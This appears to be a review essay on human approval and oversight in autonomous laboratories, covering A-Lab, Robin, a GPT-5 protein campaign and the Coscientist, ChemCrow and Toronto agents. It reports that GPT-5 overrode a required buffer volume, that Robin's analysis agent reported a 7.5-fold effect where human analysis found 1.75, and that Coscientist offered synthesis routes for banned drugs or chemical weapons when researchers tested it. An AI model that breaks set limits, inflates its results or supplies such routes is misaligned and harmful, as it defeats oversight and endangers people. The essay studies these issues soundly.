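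The same reader could have caught some of the disorder. The ordered version of Zn3Ni4(SbO6)2 should give a strong peak at 17.9 degrees, which the measured pattern lacks. For other compounds, even a careful reading of the pattern would not have been enough. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically because their atoms differ by only one electron, so the ordered and disordered versions of the lead–tin–antimony target have nearly the same pattern. For MgV4Cu3O14, the peak that would show whether the compound was ordered lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10. Someone would have had to notice that the range was too narrow when approving the method.

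Chemical composition is a similar problem. The pattern predicted for CaNi(PO3)4 is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate that contains no calcium. Measuring the elements in the sample would help show whether the calcium had gone into the compound, although in an impure sample this gives only an average. Leeman and colleagues point out that many learned societies require composition data for any new material.

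The best time to check novelty was before anyone approved the target list. The lead–tin–antimony compound, for instance, had been in the literature since 1986, under a formula with half as many atoms of each element. However, Di Gianluca and colleagues also screened out known compounds, and in a later, more thorough search they still found earlier reports of four of their 34 compositions. One of these was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical".

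Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that predicts from a compound's formula alone whether its elements will share positions. The model put the probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions, and at 20% or less for the three new compounds. A person approving a list of targets could use these predictions to decide which ones need more evidence than an X-ray pattern.

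An extra check by the A-Lab's own team also might not have changed many results. People did look at some of the badly fitted patterns. Where they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one and still counted a success if the crystal structure and overall composition matched. The second problem the critics raised came largely from this step. Human sign-off gave little protection because the rule people applied accepted the disputed results. An outside crystallographer, or a definition of success agreed before the campaign, would probably have made more difference.

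### Seventeen days and twenty-six months

The robots processed about 21 samples a day, a figure the dispute doesn't affect. They made 2.4 target compounds a day by the original count and 2.1 by the corrected one. The critics counted three correct identifications, one of which people had finished by hand, which lowers the rate to less than one every five days. The speed that most readers care about therefore depended on the final analysis.

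The correction appeared almost 26 months after the paper, about 46 times the length of the campaign. Not all of that time was needed for human checking. Leeman and colleagues posted a first version of their criticism, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), only 40 days after the paper came out, so a small group of specialists could find most of the problems within weeks. The A-Lab team does not say how long its re-analysis took, or how much of the delay came from the journal's review. Even a few weeks of checking would have taken longer than the experiments. Leeman and colleagues warn that if analysis by people is the slowest step, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

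In the meantime, *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) listed the first count, 41 of 58, among the field's early successes, 15 months after the published criticism. Checking the products before publication would have delayed the A-Lab paper, but it would have kept later authors from making this mistake.

### Human checks since the campaign

The corrected paper includes a manual refinement of every claimed success, and the authors recommend adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future platforms. These changes strengthen the final analysis but don't involve a person while the robots are running.

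*Dara* (2025) describes a newer program that searches all plausible combinations of compounds that could explain an X-ray pattern and refines each one. If several explanations fit, it presents them all, and human experts or further measurements decide between them. A laboratory could use this to pause work only on ambiguous targets, so that people would approve only the uncertain readings, provided that the software correctly identifies them.

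*A-Lab*, a conference talk by Recatala Gomez (2026), covers the A-Lab's current work on battery materials. Most battery electrodes have layered structures, and KMn3O6 was the only layered compound among the 43 original claims. The fit for KMn3O6 missed major peaks and used a structure other than the predicted one, and there was no evidence for the predicted arrangement of potassium. A program like *Dara* might have offered a known potassium manganese oxide as an alternative, but someone would still have had to decide whether that counted as a success.

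## Campaigns run in rounds, and what people did between them

The A-Lab team reported no approvals between choosing the targets and analysing the products. Campaigns that run in rounds give people more chances to take part, because between batches they can approve the next batch, edit it or simply carry it out. They can also change things such as the equipment or the list of ingredients, and in several recent campaigns these changes seem to have mattered more than checking individual proposals.

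### Robin and its ranked list of drugs

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin from language-model agents that search the literature, suggest experiments and analyse data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for a drug to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to it, each with a laboratory test. A second language model ranked these proposals by comparing them in pairs. The test in the top-ranked proposal measured how well cells from the back of the eye engulf waste, which they do poorly in people with the disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 candidate treatments that might help the cells engulf more waste.

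The researchers tested the top five, one of which was a pair of drugs. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. They also had to work out the detailed protocol, since Robin produces only an outline. One compound, Y-27632, increased engulfing, and the researchers followed Robin's recommendation to measure gene activity in cells treated with it. Robin then proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of them, and ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, had a larger effect than Y-27632.

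The campaign therefore had two rounds of drug tests and one follow-up experiment. Exposing the cells to the drug and the beads took four hours, but the cells first needed seven days to mature after covering the plate. Each round therefore took at least a week unless the researchers grew cells in advance.

The people doing the bench work in this campaign also made decisions. In the first round, they took the candidates in ranked order and decided only where to cut off the list. Changing the test was a bigger decision, because a drug that helps cells engulf beads may not help them engulf the material they have to clear in the eye.

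The team also had to choose doses. When the literature gave several concentrations for a drug, they used the highest, so they tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, although both drugs act on the same enzyme. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. Someone reviewing the second round before it ran could have asked for equal doses of the two drugs.

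In the last round of analysis, Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results support the drug, but a researcher deciding whether to continue might react very differently to them. According to the methods section, the human analysis differed only in subtracting a background signal, which was minimal, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The methods section also lists doses for 21 substances, while the two rounds described in the main text account for 16.

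The preprint describes Robin as automating "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The later *Nature* abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), claims only that it automates hypothesis generation and data analysis. That wording fits the campaign better, because people set the doses and changed the test. FutureHouse (2025) has since added a test in human retinal cells, but its team acknowledges in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that ripasudil needs more validation before it counts as a viable treatment.

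### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gave much more of the bench work to robots. They connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), salts, sugars and other reagents. They measured success by the cost of the mixture per gram of protein.

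GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each and four copies of every recipe. The robots mixed and incubated them and measured the protein, and software returned the results to GPT-5. The campaign had six rounds, numbered 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed during or after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Diluted or replaced stock solutions that the robots dispensed unreliably |
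| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and a preprint on the previous record |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Retested the best recipes in larger vessels and gave GPT-5 some of the results |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Introduced an expert-written scoring guide for the next designs |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Campaign ended |

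The rows add up to 480 plates and 28,008 recipes, although the paper gives the recipe total as 29,527. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes. Smith and colleagues also report these larger totals but attribute only 480 plates to GPT-5, so the smaller figures are better for judging what the model did.

The campaign took six months. The first three rounds averaged about forty days each, and the last three about twenty. Most reactions needed only 20 hours of incubation. Much of the remaining time probably went to work such as improving the stock solutions and buying reagents, and to waiting for the robots, since the laboratory was sometimes so busy that incubations ran to 30 hours.

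Before a plate ran, a program checked its layout, its controls, the number of copies, and whether each reagent was available in a permitted volume. Some designs failed these checks, so Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed. They describe no step at which a person approved a plate.

The campaign ran 480 plates and lost only two to serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, and the mixtures exceeded the planned volume. The team then updated the program to catch this. In the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose from GPT-5's list of reagents, and no protein formed. A biochemist would have rejected this second plate at a glance, but saving both plates would have required someone to look at all 480.

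People prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the robots. The author contributions list eight people for this work and six for monitoring the laboratory remotely. None of this required decisions about recipes, but other work between rounds affected the search. GPT-5's early notes recorded that copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. After these changes, typical variation fell to 17%.

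GPT-5 also suggested more than twenty new reagents. The staff bought those that were commercially available, and several ended up in the best recipes. They left out most of the suggested enzymes because they could not buy them, which limited the search just as rejecting those enzymes on scientific grounds would have.

Results improved sharply in round 3. According to OpenAI's announcement, it took three rounds and two months to reach the new record after GPT-5 got its tools and papers. Smith and colleagues also credit the better DNA and lysate. Because all these changes happened at the same time, we cannot tell from the campaign how much each one helped.

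The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Staff ran this test by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, the type of vessel used for the previous record. They would not have singled out this recipe from the robots' plate results alone. In the plates, it made 0.29 grams of protein per litre, while another finalist with almost the same cost per litre made 0.78, although that finalist's replicates varied widely.

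More than half of the saving per litre must have come from using less lysate and DNA, and GPT-5 did not choose the amounts of either. Ginkgo's staff wrote the standard protocol, which added fixed amounts of both to every reaction. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost of $1,676 a litre, so removing every other ingredient would have saved less than $168. The new recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 a gram, or about $1,283 a litre, $393 less than the old one. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with the smaller amounts, and its best recipe yielded 27% more protein than the previous record. Some of that increase may be due to the improved lysate and DNA.

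The result may not carry over to every protein. When the team tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough to see on a standard gel.

### Steering a two-year campaign without stopping it

The Boston University campaign of more than 25,000 experiments had no regular rounds. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which five 3D printers made small plastic shells and a robot arm moved each one to a machine that crushed it. The software chose another design whenever a printer was free. The campaign had stages only because people repeatedly changed how the system worked.

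The team wanted shells that absorb as much energy as possible without passing on a damaging force, as good packaging does. They measured this as

efficiency = energy absorbed before the stress passes a limit ÷ (limit × complete compression)

A perfect shell would push back exactly at the limit until it was completely flat. One that averaged 80% of the limit until it had lost 90% of its height would have an efficiency of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Balsa wood held the record at 71.8%.

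The software could vary eleven features of the shape and choose among seven plastics. The system was running for about 60% of the campaign and did about 50 experiments a day during that time. At that rate, 25,387 experiments would take around 850 days including downtime, which roughly matches the two years the team reports. Snapp and colleagues highlight three changes that people made.

| Experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency |
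|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | A low score could have several different causes | Tracked each shell's best efficiency and the stress limit at which it occurred | From 45% to 55% |
| 15,678 | Many shells had the right mass but the wrong height | Cooled the plastic before the robot removed it | From 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The model underestimated the best shells | Chose designs with a model fitted only to results near the best one | From 70.6% to 75.2% |

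The record of 75.2% came at experiment 21,285, about ten weeks of running time after the last of these changes. Copies of the record design averaged 73.1%, still above balsa's figure.

The changes may not have caused all of the gains that followed them. The team did not run a second system without the changes, and the software might have found better shells anyway. Snapp and colleagues say that they did not design the campaign as a speed test, and that a fixed procedure for human involvement would have prevented people from adapting to unexpected problems. The effect of the cooling change is the easiest to explain, because the robot had been bending warm shells as it pulled them off the printer, and searching for better shapes could not have fixed that.

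People rarely chose individual experiments. *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists 730 valid experiments that people selected by hand, out of 13,250. The rest came from at least twenty selection rules, which the team introduced one after another as their thinking changed. One rule limited the choice to low-density designs, after the team noticed that all the best shells used little material for their size. The software could calculate density before printing, so this rule avoided printing shells that were too dense to perform well.

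The team checked some of the software's judgements without pausing the campaign. If a shell was too badly formed to test, the software marked the design as unprintable and avoided similar ones, and a person confirmed the label later. A wrong label could affect the search until the check, but the printers did not stand idle until someone looked at a failed print. Snapp and colleagues write that a human decision at each point "would have made the pace of experimentation impossible".

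The group's guide to running such campaigns describes this as taking part "without being in the loop". Snapp and Brown advise people to revisit the range of each variable, the measure of success, the type of model, the data used to fit it, the formula that scores candidates, and the method for finding the highest score. They recommend four kinds of plot for deciding when to change them.

The most useful comparison for the third change in the table is between the model's predictions and the measured results. When the model was fitted to all 13,250 valid results, its predictions levelled off at an efficiency of about 70%, so it could not distinguish a very good shell from a record-breaking one. A model fitted to 4,060 results near the best shell did better, but one fitted to only 410 did worse. Someone looking only at the next proposed design would have been unlikely to spot this problem.

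Snapp and Brown also warn against automatically rejecting unusual results, because a record-breaking sample is likely to look like an outlier. They suggest checking whether the experiment ran correctly instead. That check would have kept the falsely high score after the power failure out of Ada's search without discarding real discoveries.

Almost half of all the experiments, 12,137, gave no valid data. Some of these still showed which shapes the printers could not make. But an alert whenever the share of rejected shells rose might have led people to the warm-plastic problem sooner than watching the plots did.

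### Laboratories that do not wait for one another

Waiting is harder to avoid when a campaign involves several sites. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and Han Hao led a search for organic laser materials, carbon-based molecules that can amplify light. Six teams in five laboratories took part, according to *Published in the journal Science* (2024) by the Acceleration Consortium, a group based at the University of Toronto that develops self-driving laboratories.

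The campaign's preprint, *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), describes a cloud-based system that let the sites share the work of designing, making and testing molecules. The work was asynchronous, so the sites did not have to start and finish each step together.

Suppose one laboratory needs two days to make a batch of molecules and another needs five. If both must finish before either gets a new batch, each completes four batches in twenty days, for a total of eight. If each gets a new batch as soon as it finishes, the faster laboratory no longer waits and completes ten, while the slower one still completes four, for a total of fourteen.

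The disadvantage is that the software must choose the fast laboratory's next batch before it has the slow laboratory's results. It might send the fast laboratory several molecules similar to one that is about to fail in the slow laboratory. The software can reduce this risk by using predictions in place of the missing results, much as it does when it fills a round.

Working asynchronously also cannot remove the wait between steps that depend on each other. The collaborators scaled up materials in Vancouver and sent them to Japan, where a team made the final devices. That team could not start on a material until it arrived.

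Human approval fits into this arrangement if each site approves its own work, because a chemist who takes a day to consider a molecule then delays only that laboratory. If one person had to approve a joint batch for all five laboratories, every site would have to wait, and the campaign would lose much of the benefit of working asynchronously. Describing the campaign as "asynchronous" doesn't establish which of these happened, or whether anyone approved the molecules at all, because molecules on a shared work list can go straight to a robot or to a chemist who may reject them.

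The search found at least 21 top-performing candidates in two months. The University of Toronto contrasts this with 10 to 20 new candidates in the previous few decades. The comparison suggests a large gain, but it sets a coordinated effort by six teams against a field whose total effort nobody has measured. The project began in 2018, so the two months cover the optimisation campaign but not the years of preparation.

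### When bench work amounts to approval

Bench work counts as approval only if the person sees what the software has proposed, understands it well enough to judge it, and can turn down one proposal without stopping everything else. Being able to refuse to carry out a step is not enough, because then every technician who refilled a bottle would be approving the experiments that used it.

Robin's researchers met all of these conditions. They had a ranked list with a report on every drug, and they could test any part of it. The people who loaded Ginkgo's robots could stop them, but the work gave them no practical way to reject a single recipe. Someone refilling a glucose supply handles a container that may serve thousands of recipes, and would have to open the design file to find a bad one. Loading the robots was a manual step, like the work of the technician who moved plates for the 2004 robot.

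Loading plastic into the Boston printers was sometimes just a manual step and sometimes a decision about which experiments were possible. Each printer held two plastics at a time, and the software could choose only designs that used one of them. Replacing an empty spool with the same plastic left those options unchanged. But the team also changed the mix of plastics to pursue particular goals, which changed the designs available to the software. The campaign used 109 spools, and a reader could not tell the two kinds of change apart from a log that recorded only "spool changed".

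When scientists change an experiment to suit the materials they can get, the change can look more like an approval decision than it is. Robin's researchers used beads because they had access to them, and Ginkgo's staff left out enzymes they could not buy. Both choices changed which experiments ran, so a reader should record them as human decisions, along with the reason for each. But they don't show that anyone judged the original proposal unsound.

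### What a decision between rounds can add

The best argument for pausing between rounds is that people can notice problems the software cannot represent. The Boston software could change the shape of a shell but not the temperature at which the robot removed it. GPT-5 could report that replicates of its experiments varied, but a person had to find out which stock solutions were causing problems. People can also add options, as Ginkgo's staff did when they bought new reagents.

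The evidence that checking each proposal helps is weaker. In the first three rounds of the protein campaign, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to choose among them. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced good recipes, and costs continued to fall in the two rounds without scoring. This is only a rough test because so much else changed between rounds, but it gives no sign that the reviews helped.

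Human experts may not do much better when the choices are close. Ghareeb and colleagues asked experts to compare pairs of drugs that Robin had proposed, and showed them some pairs twice. The experts picked the same drug in only 61% of the repeated comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. The language model that ranked the drugs was consistent in 88%. A consistent choice can still be wrong, and the team had used earlier expert choices to write the model's instructions. But if an expert's preference often changes on a second look, waiting for that expert to approve each drug probably won't improve the search much.

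These results come from campaigns where a bad proposal wasted a plate, a plastic shell or some cells. If one mistake could injure someone or use up a rare tissue sample, checking every proposal could be worthwhile even if almost all of them were sound. A day of review adds little to a round that needs a week of cell growth, but the Boston system would run about 50 fewer experiments if its printers had to wait that day.

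### Signs that approval has become a formality

One sign that approval has become a formality is that the approver never changes anything. Robin's researchers tested the first five candidates in the order of the ranking. If they had done the same for twenty rounds, the ranking would effectively have determined what they tested. An unbroken record of acceptance can also mean that the proposals are good, so it is a reason to look more closely but doesn't settle the question.

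The time an approval takes is often a better guide to what the person checked. The last round of the protein campaign contained 7,809 recipes. Reading each for ten seconds would take nearly 22 hours, so anyone who approved such a round in an afternoon would be relying on a summary. A summary can be enough for checking the budget or the list of reagents, but the approval record should then show that the person checked only that.

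The value of an approval also depends on what the approver sees. Someone deciding whether to pursue ripasudil from the software's 7.5-fold figure would have had no reason to suspect that another analysis of the same data gave 1.75. An approver who can open the raw measurements, and sometimes does, has a better chance of finding such a gap. Approval also has little value if the robots have started the next batch before it arrives.

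A laboratory can test its approval step by occasionally submitting a proposal that the approver should reject, while blocking the robots from running it. The plate with only glucose and ribose would be a good choice. If the approver accepts it, the laboratory could drop the approval step and lose very little, or give the approver fewer proposals and more time to read them.

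## Chemistry agents built on language models

A reviewer can spot a plate that contains only glucose and ribose because people have already fixed the goal, the reagents and the layout. An agent (a language model connected to tools it can operate) can start with only a request such as "make an insect repellent", then pick a compound, look up a way to make it and write the instructions for a robot. The person who types that request cannot describe every possible experiment, as Ada's researchers could by giving two ranges.

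### Approving a plan or a set of limits

When there is no fixed list of candidates, a person can approve a plan or a set of limits. A plan is one procedure that the agent has already written, with its ingredients, amounts, times and temperatures. In the gel laboratory, it would be the recipe for the next gel and the robot's steps for making it. A person approves a set of limits before the agent writes the procedures, and the agent can then run any experiment within them. The limits might allow up to sixty gels, made without heating from the bottles on one shelf.

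A scientist who approves each plan can see exactly what the robot will do, but has to read a new plan for every experiment. Approving limits instead takes only one decision, but the scientist has to imagine what an agent might do within them. Even with a limit as narrow as "the bottles on one shelf", the scientist has to check whether any of the chemicals react dangerously with one another.

The candidate space can also change during a campaign. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. In a purely computational search for laser molecules, the agent began with 360 candidates and, after 16 results, enlarged the space to 2,592 using a rule based on the best molecules so far. The operator kept control over such expansions, but a person who had approved only the first space would have seen about a seventh of the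 final one.

### Coscientist

Coscientist and ChemCrow, both from 2023, were among the first language-model agents to operate real chemistry equipment. Both used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but reviewers still cite them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, credits Coscientist with autonomously planning and executing catalytic reactions, so the human role in those experiments is worth establishing.

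Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave Coscientist access to web search, equipment manuals, a programming environment and laboratory hardware. In the main experiment, they asked it to carry out Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two standard ways of using a palladium catalyst to join carbon-based molecules. They supplied a plate of stock solutions that included several starting materials, two catalysts and two bases.

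Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The first version used the wrong command for the module that heats and shakes the plate, so Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it. The corrected program ran, and chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

The paper states that "no human decision-making was involved", although people moved the plates by hand. This is fair for the steps between the request and the reactions, but people had already chosen both reactions and stocked the plate, which kept the candidate space small. The paper does not report whether anyone reviewed the program before the robot ran it, so that entry is "not reported".

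When the team repeated the planning, Coscientist sometimes chose different reagents for the same reaction. Someone approving the request would therefore have needed to see the plan to know which experiment the robot was going to run.

In another test, Coscientist had to work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It measured how the samples absorbed light and wrote code to identify the colours, but a person had to prompt it to consider how different colours absorb light. The main text of the preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), mentions neither this hint nor that people moved the plates by hand. Anyone judging a system's autonomy should therefore read the latest version of the paper.

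Coscientist also wrote code that ran successfully at Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that lets customers operate its laboratory remotely. The sample was a caffeine standard, and the company's software chose most of the settings. An air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. Someone approving the plan could not have foreseen this, because the plan was sound and the fault arose while the equipment was running.

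Results repeatedly guided later choices in only one part of the study, which involved no new experiments. Coscientist had up to 20 attempts to find reaction conditions with a high yield, and the researchers looked up each yield in published data. It did better than a standard form of Bayesian optimisation. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen the data during training, but they considered this unlikely to explain the result because its first guesses were sometimes poor.

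In the preprint, the researchers also asked the agent how to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons, without carrying out any of the syntheses. It offered a route for four. At least in this early system, then, the model's refusals were not a reliable substitute for having a person approve plans.

### ChemCrow and its permission step

In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) described ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to eighteen chemistry and search tools. They linked it to RoboRXN, a synthesis robot that IBM operates remotely. In response to written requests, ChemCrow chose the compounds and planned how to make them, and the robot made the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts.

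Some procedures failed the robot's automatic checks at first, for example because they used too little solvent. A chemist would normally correct such errors, but ChemCrow used the error messages to revise the procedure until it passed, then asked the user for permission to start. This order is sensible because the user approves the version that the robot will run. Each approval covered one synthesis, which involved between an hour and a day of stirring.

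The abstract says that the agent "autonomously planned and executed" these syntheses, but the permission step appears only in the description of the tools. The paper does not report how long users took to give permission or whether they ever refused it. It does acknowledge that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result by using them one at a time.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents in chemistry, gives a system a lower autonomy level if routine physical work requires a permission step like this one. Human monitoring and an emergency stop do not necessarily lower the level. A laboratory that wants a high rating therefore has a reason to replace approvals with an emergency stop, which only helps if someone notices the problem in time.

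ChemCrow's best-known result is a new chromophore, a compound that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. The researchers asked for one that absorbs most strongly at 369 nanometres. ChemCrow trained a statistical model on existing data and suggested a molecule, which absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres.

People probably made the chromophore by hand, without the robot. An appendix to the preprint of the same title (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes the four robotic syntheses as taking place in a 100-millilitre steel reactor, but the chromophore procedure uses round-bottomed flasks and purification columns. Bran, Cox and colleagues report no second attempt that used the measured wavelength to improve the suggestion.

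The table separates the work on real equipment from the work on stored data.

| Result | Where it happened | What people did | Did results guide further experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist's colour puzzle | Liquid handler and plate reader | Set the puzzle and gave a hint | No, one set of measurements led to an answer |
| Coscientist's caffeine test | Emerald Cloud Lab | Requested the test | No |
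| Coscientist's two coupling reactions | Liquid handler | Chose the reactions, stocked and moved the plates | No |
| Coscientist's search for high yields | Published data | Chose the data and allowed 20 attempts | Yes, but with no new reactions |
| ChemCrow's repellent and catalysts | IBM's robot | Requested each type of compound and gave permission | No |
| ChemCrow's chromophore | Probably an ordinary bench | Chose the wavelength and made the compound | No |

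These were demonstrations that an agent could turn a request into working laboratory instructions. None was a closed-loop campaign on physical equipment.

### The Toronto campaign

The dye campaign that Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in November 2026 ran in a loop on a real instrument, and their paper documents an approved set of limits in unusual detail. The instrument separates the compounds in a sample by liquid chromatography and then identifies them by mass. Each measurement begins with an injection of a tiny amount of one sample.

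The agent itself had proposed testing six oxidising systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, for 28 wells on a plate. Once people had prepared the plate, the agent could choose only among these 28 samples, so it had far fewer options than a written request might suggest.

| Point in the campaign | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and measure | Person decided | A researcher approved an objective that the agent had worded |
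| Candidate space | Person decided | Chemists reviewed the 28-well design that the agent had proposed |
| Method and limits | Person decided, once | One approval covered the method, injection volume, budget and permitted wells |
| Each measurement | Software decided the order and most repeats | The agent needed no further approval for a measurement |
| Decision to stop | Person decided most of it | A researcher asked for every well to be measured |
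| Final analysis | Person decided | Chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye |
| Physical handling | Person did manual work | People pipetted, filtered and loaded the samples |
| Failures | Software flagged them, person asked for more repeats | The agent marked two samples as probable failed transfers |

The researcher gave the agent the requirements, and the agent drafted the limits. A screen then displayed the objective, the permitted wells, the budget and the measurement method, with buttons to approve or deny them. The agent had written the objective from the researcher's message, so the researcher needed to check that it matched the request.

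A separate switch allowed the agent to operate the instrument. Software checked each request against the limits and the state of the instrument before anything ran.

The switch alone allowed the agent to submit 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and a reader who looked only at the approval screen would miss them. The agent submitted another 20 during the campaign, so about a third of its 31 injections came before the main sign-off point.

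Of the 20 campaign injections, 16 were of samples that nobody had measured before and four were repeats. The researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 outside the approval screen, but the campaign never used the extra ten.

The researcher's accompanying instruction to measure every well had a larger effect. The agent could still choose the order and repeat measurements, but it could no longer skip a sample that looked unpromising, which was the most interesting choice it had. Someone checking the record for broken limits would notice the change from 20 to 30 but could easily overlook the instruction.

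The agent submitted 13 samples during the 8 hours and 27 minutes when no researcher sent a message, which is good evidence that it did not need a researcher's decision for each measurement. The gap is weaker evidence that the work ran unattended, because a person can visit an instrument without sending a message. Liu and colleagues list a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as a future improvement.

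The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The best sample contained the highest amount of potassium permanganate, and its yield was about 30% of the theoretical maximum. The pattern among the four permanganate samples was odd, however:

| Permanganate, relative to starting material | Dye produced, relative to the best sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 4 | 100% |

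A second analysis of the same measurements, using the instrument maker's software, found the same dip at the third strength. The dip could reflect real chemistry or a mistake in preparing that well. Another injection from the well could not distinguish between these, because it would measure the same mixture. Someone would have had to repeat the reaction, which the agent had no means of doing.

People also checked the agent's conclusions from the data. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that an agent can follow a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still attach an unsupported explanation to it, which nothing in the physical loop will catch. In Toronto, the chemists' review and the comparison with an authentic sample provided that check. The approved limits could not have provided it because they controlled which measurements the agent made, not how it interpreted them.

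### How the approved budget shaped the search

The physical campaign could not show whether the agent was good at choosing wells, because the researcher had asked for all of them. The replay of the stored data tested this by giving the agent the result for a well only after it had selected that well, as in Eve's replay. The team planned three runs at each of nine budgets, but ran the budgets of 20 and 28 only once each because model use cost more at larger budgets.

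| Budget (injections) | Runs that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

A random search's chance of finding the best of the 28 wells is its budget divided by 28. Searching in random order would reach that well at the 14.5th injection on average, while the agent typically reached it at about the seventh. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because three random searches with a budget of eight would all succeed only about 2% of the time.

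With a budget of 28 injections, the agent did not need to choose between wells, and it swept through the plate, reaching the best well only at the 21st injection. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a scoring formula picks the next experiment, and the budget usually affects only when the search stops. This agent had no such formula. Its language model chose each well after reading the objective, the results so far and the number of injections remaining, so the budget could influence every choice.

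The task's wording may also have contributed. The agent had to find the best strength of each oxidising system and rank all six while using few injections. If it had enough injections to measure every well, going through the plate in order was a reasonable way to produce a complete ranking. The team used the same instructions with smaller budgets, and those budgets forced the agent to look for informative wells first.

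The figure of 21 also depends on the plate's layout. Permanganate was in the fifth row and its strongest mixture was in the fourth column, so going row by row would reach that well at the 20th position. If permanganate had been in the first row, the same unselective sweep would have reached the best well at the fourth injection and looked very efficient.

Random order is also a weak comparison, as the paper acknowledges. A chemist who first tested the strongest mixture of each oxidising system, in plate order, would have reached the best well at the fifth injection. Starting with the weakest mixtures would have pointed to permanganate after six injections, and testing the rest of its row would have found the best well by the ninth. The agent found it at the seventh, which is good but no better than a sensible fixed rule might achieve.

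It is also unclear how much the agent learned from the measurements. It found the best well in two of the three runs with only four injections, which suggests that it may have favored permanganate from the start. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured results left an agent's performance almost unchanged, a sign that it was relying on prior knowledge. The Toronto team could run a similar test by shuffling the stored results among the wells. If the agent still chose permanganate first and kept choosing it, the results would not be guiding it.

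The replay used one plate and one model, Claude Opus 5, with no more than three runs per budget, so its results don't show that eight injections are enough for other plates. A budget can act as an instruction, which is the more useful lesson for an approver. Liu and colleagues recommend stating whether the priority is to find the best condition quickly or to describe the whole plate.

A laboratory could also approve a small number of injections first and add more after looking at the results. On this plate, eight injections were enough to find the best well in every run, and twelve were enough to rank all six systems. But the approval screen would have to allow amendments, which the Toronto screen did not.

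### Agents that set up the campaign as well

Möller and colleagues tested their agent in two physical campaigns in which it wrote the program that ran the search. People had to approve the program as well as the next experiment, because a mistake in the program could affect every later experiment.

The first campaign mixed ethanol with a detergent to change a droplet's contact angle, the angle between its edge and the surface it sits on. The operator wanted an angle of 65 degrees, plus or minus one, and told the agent to proceed in small steps that a person would approve.

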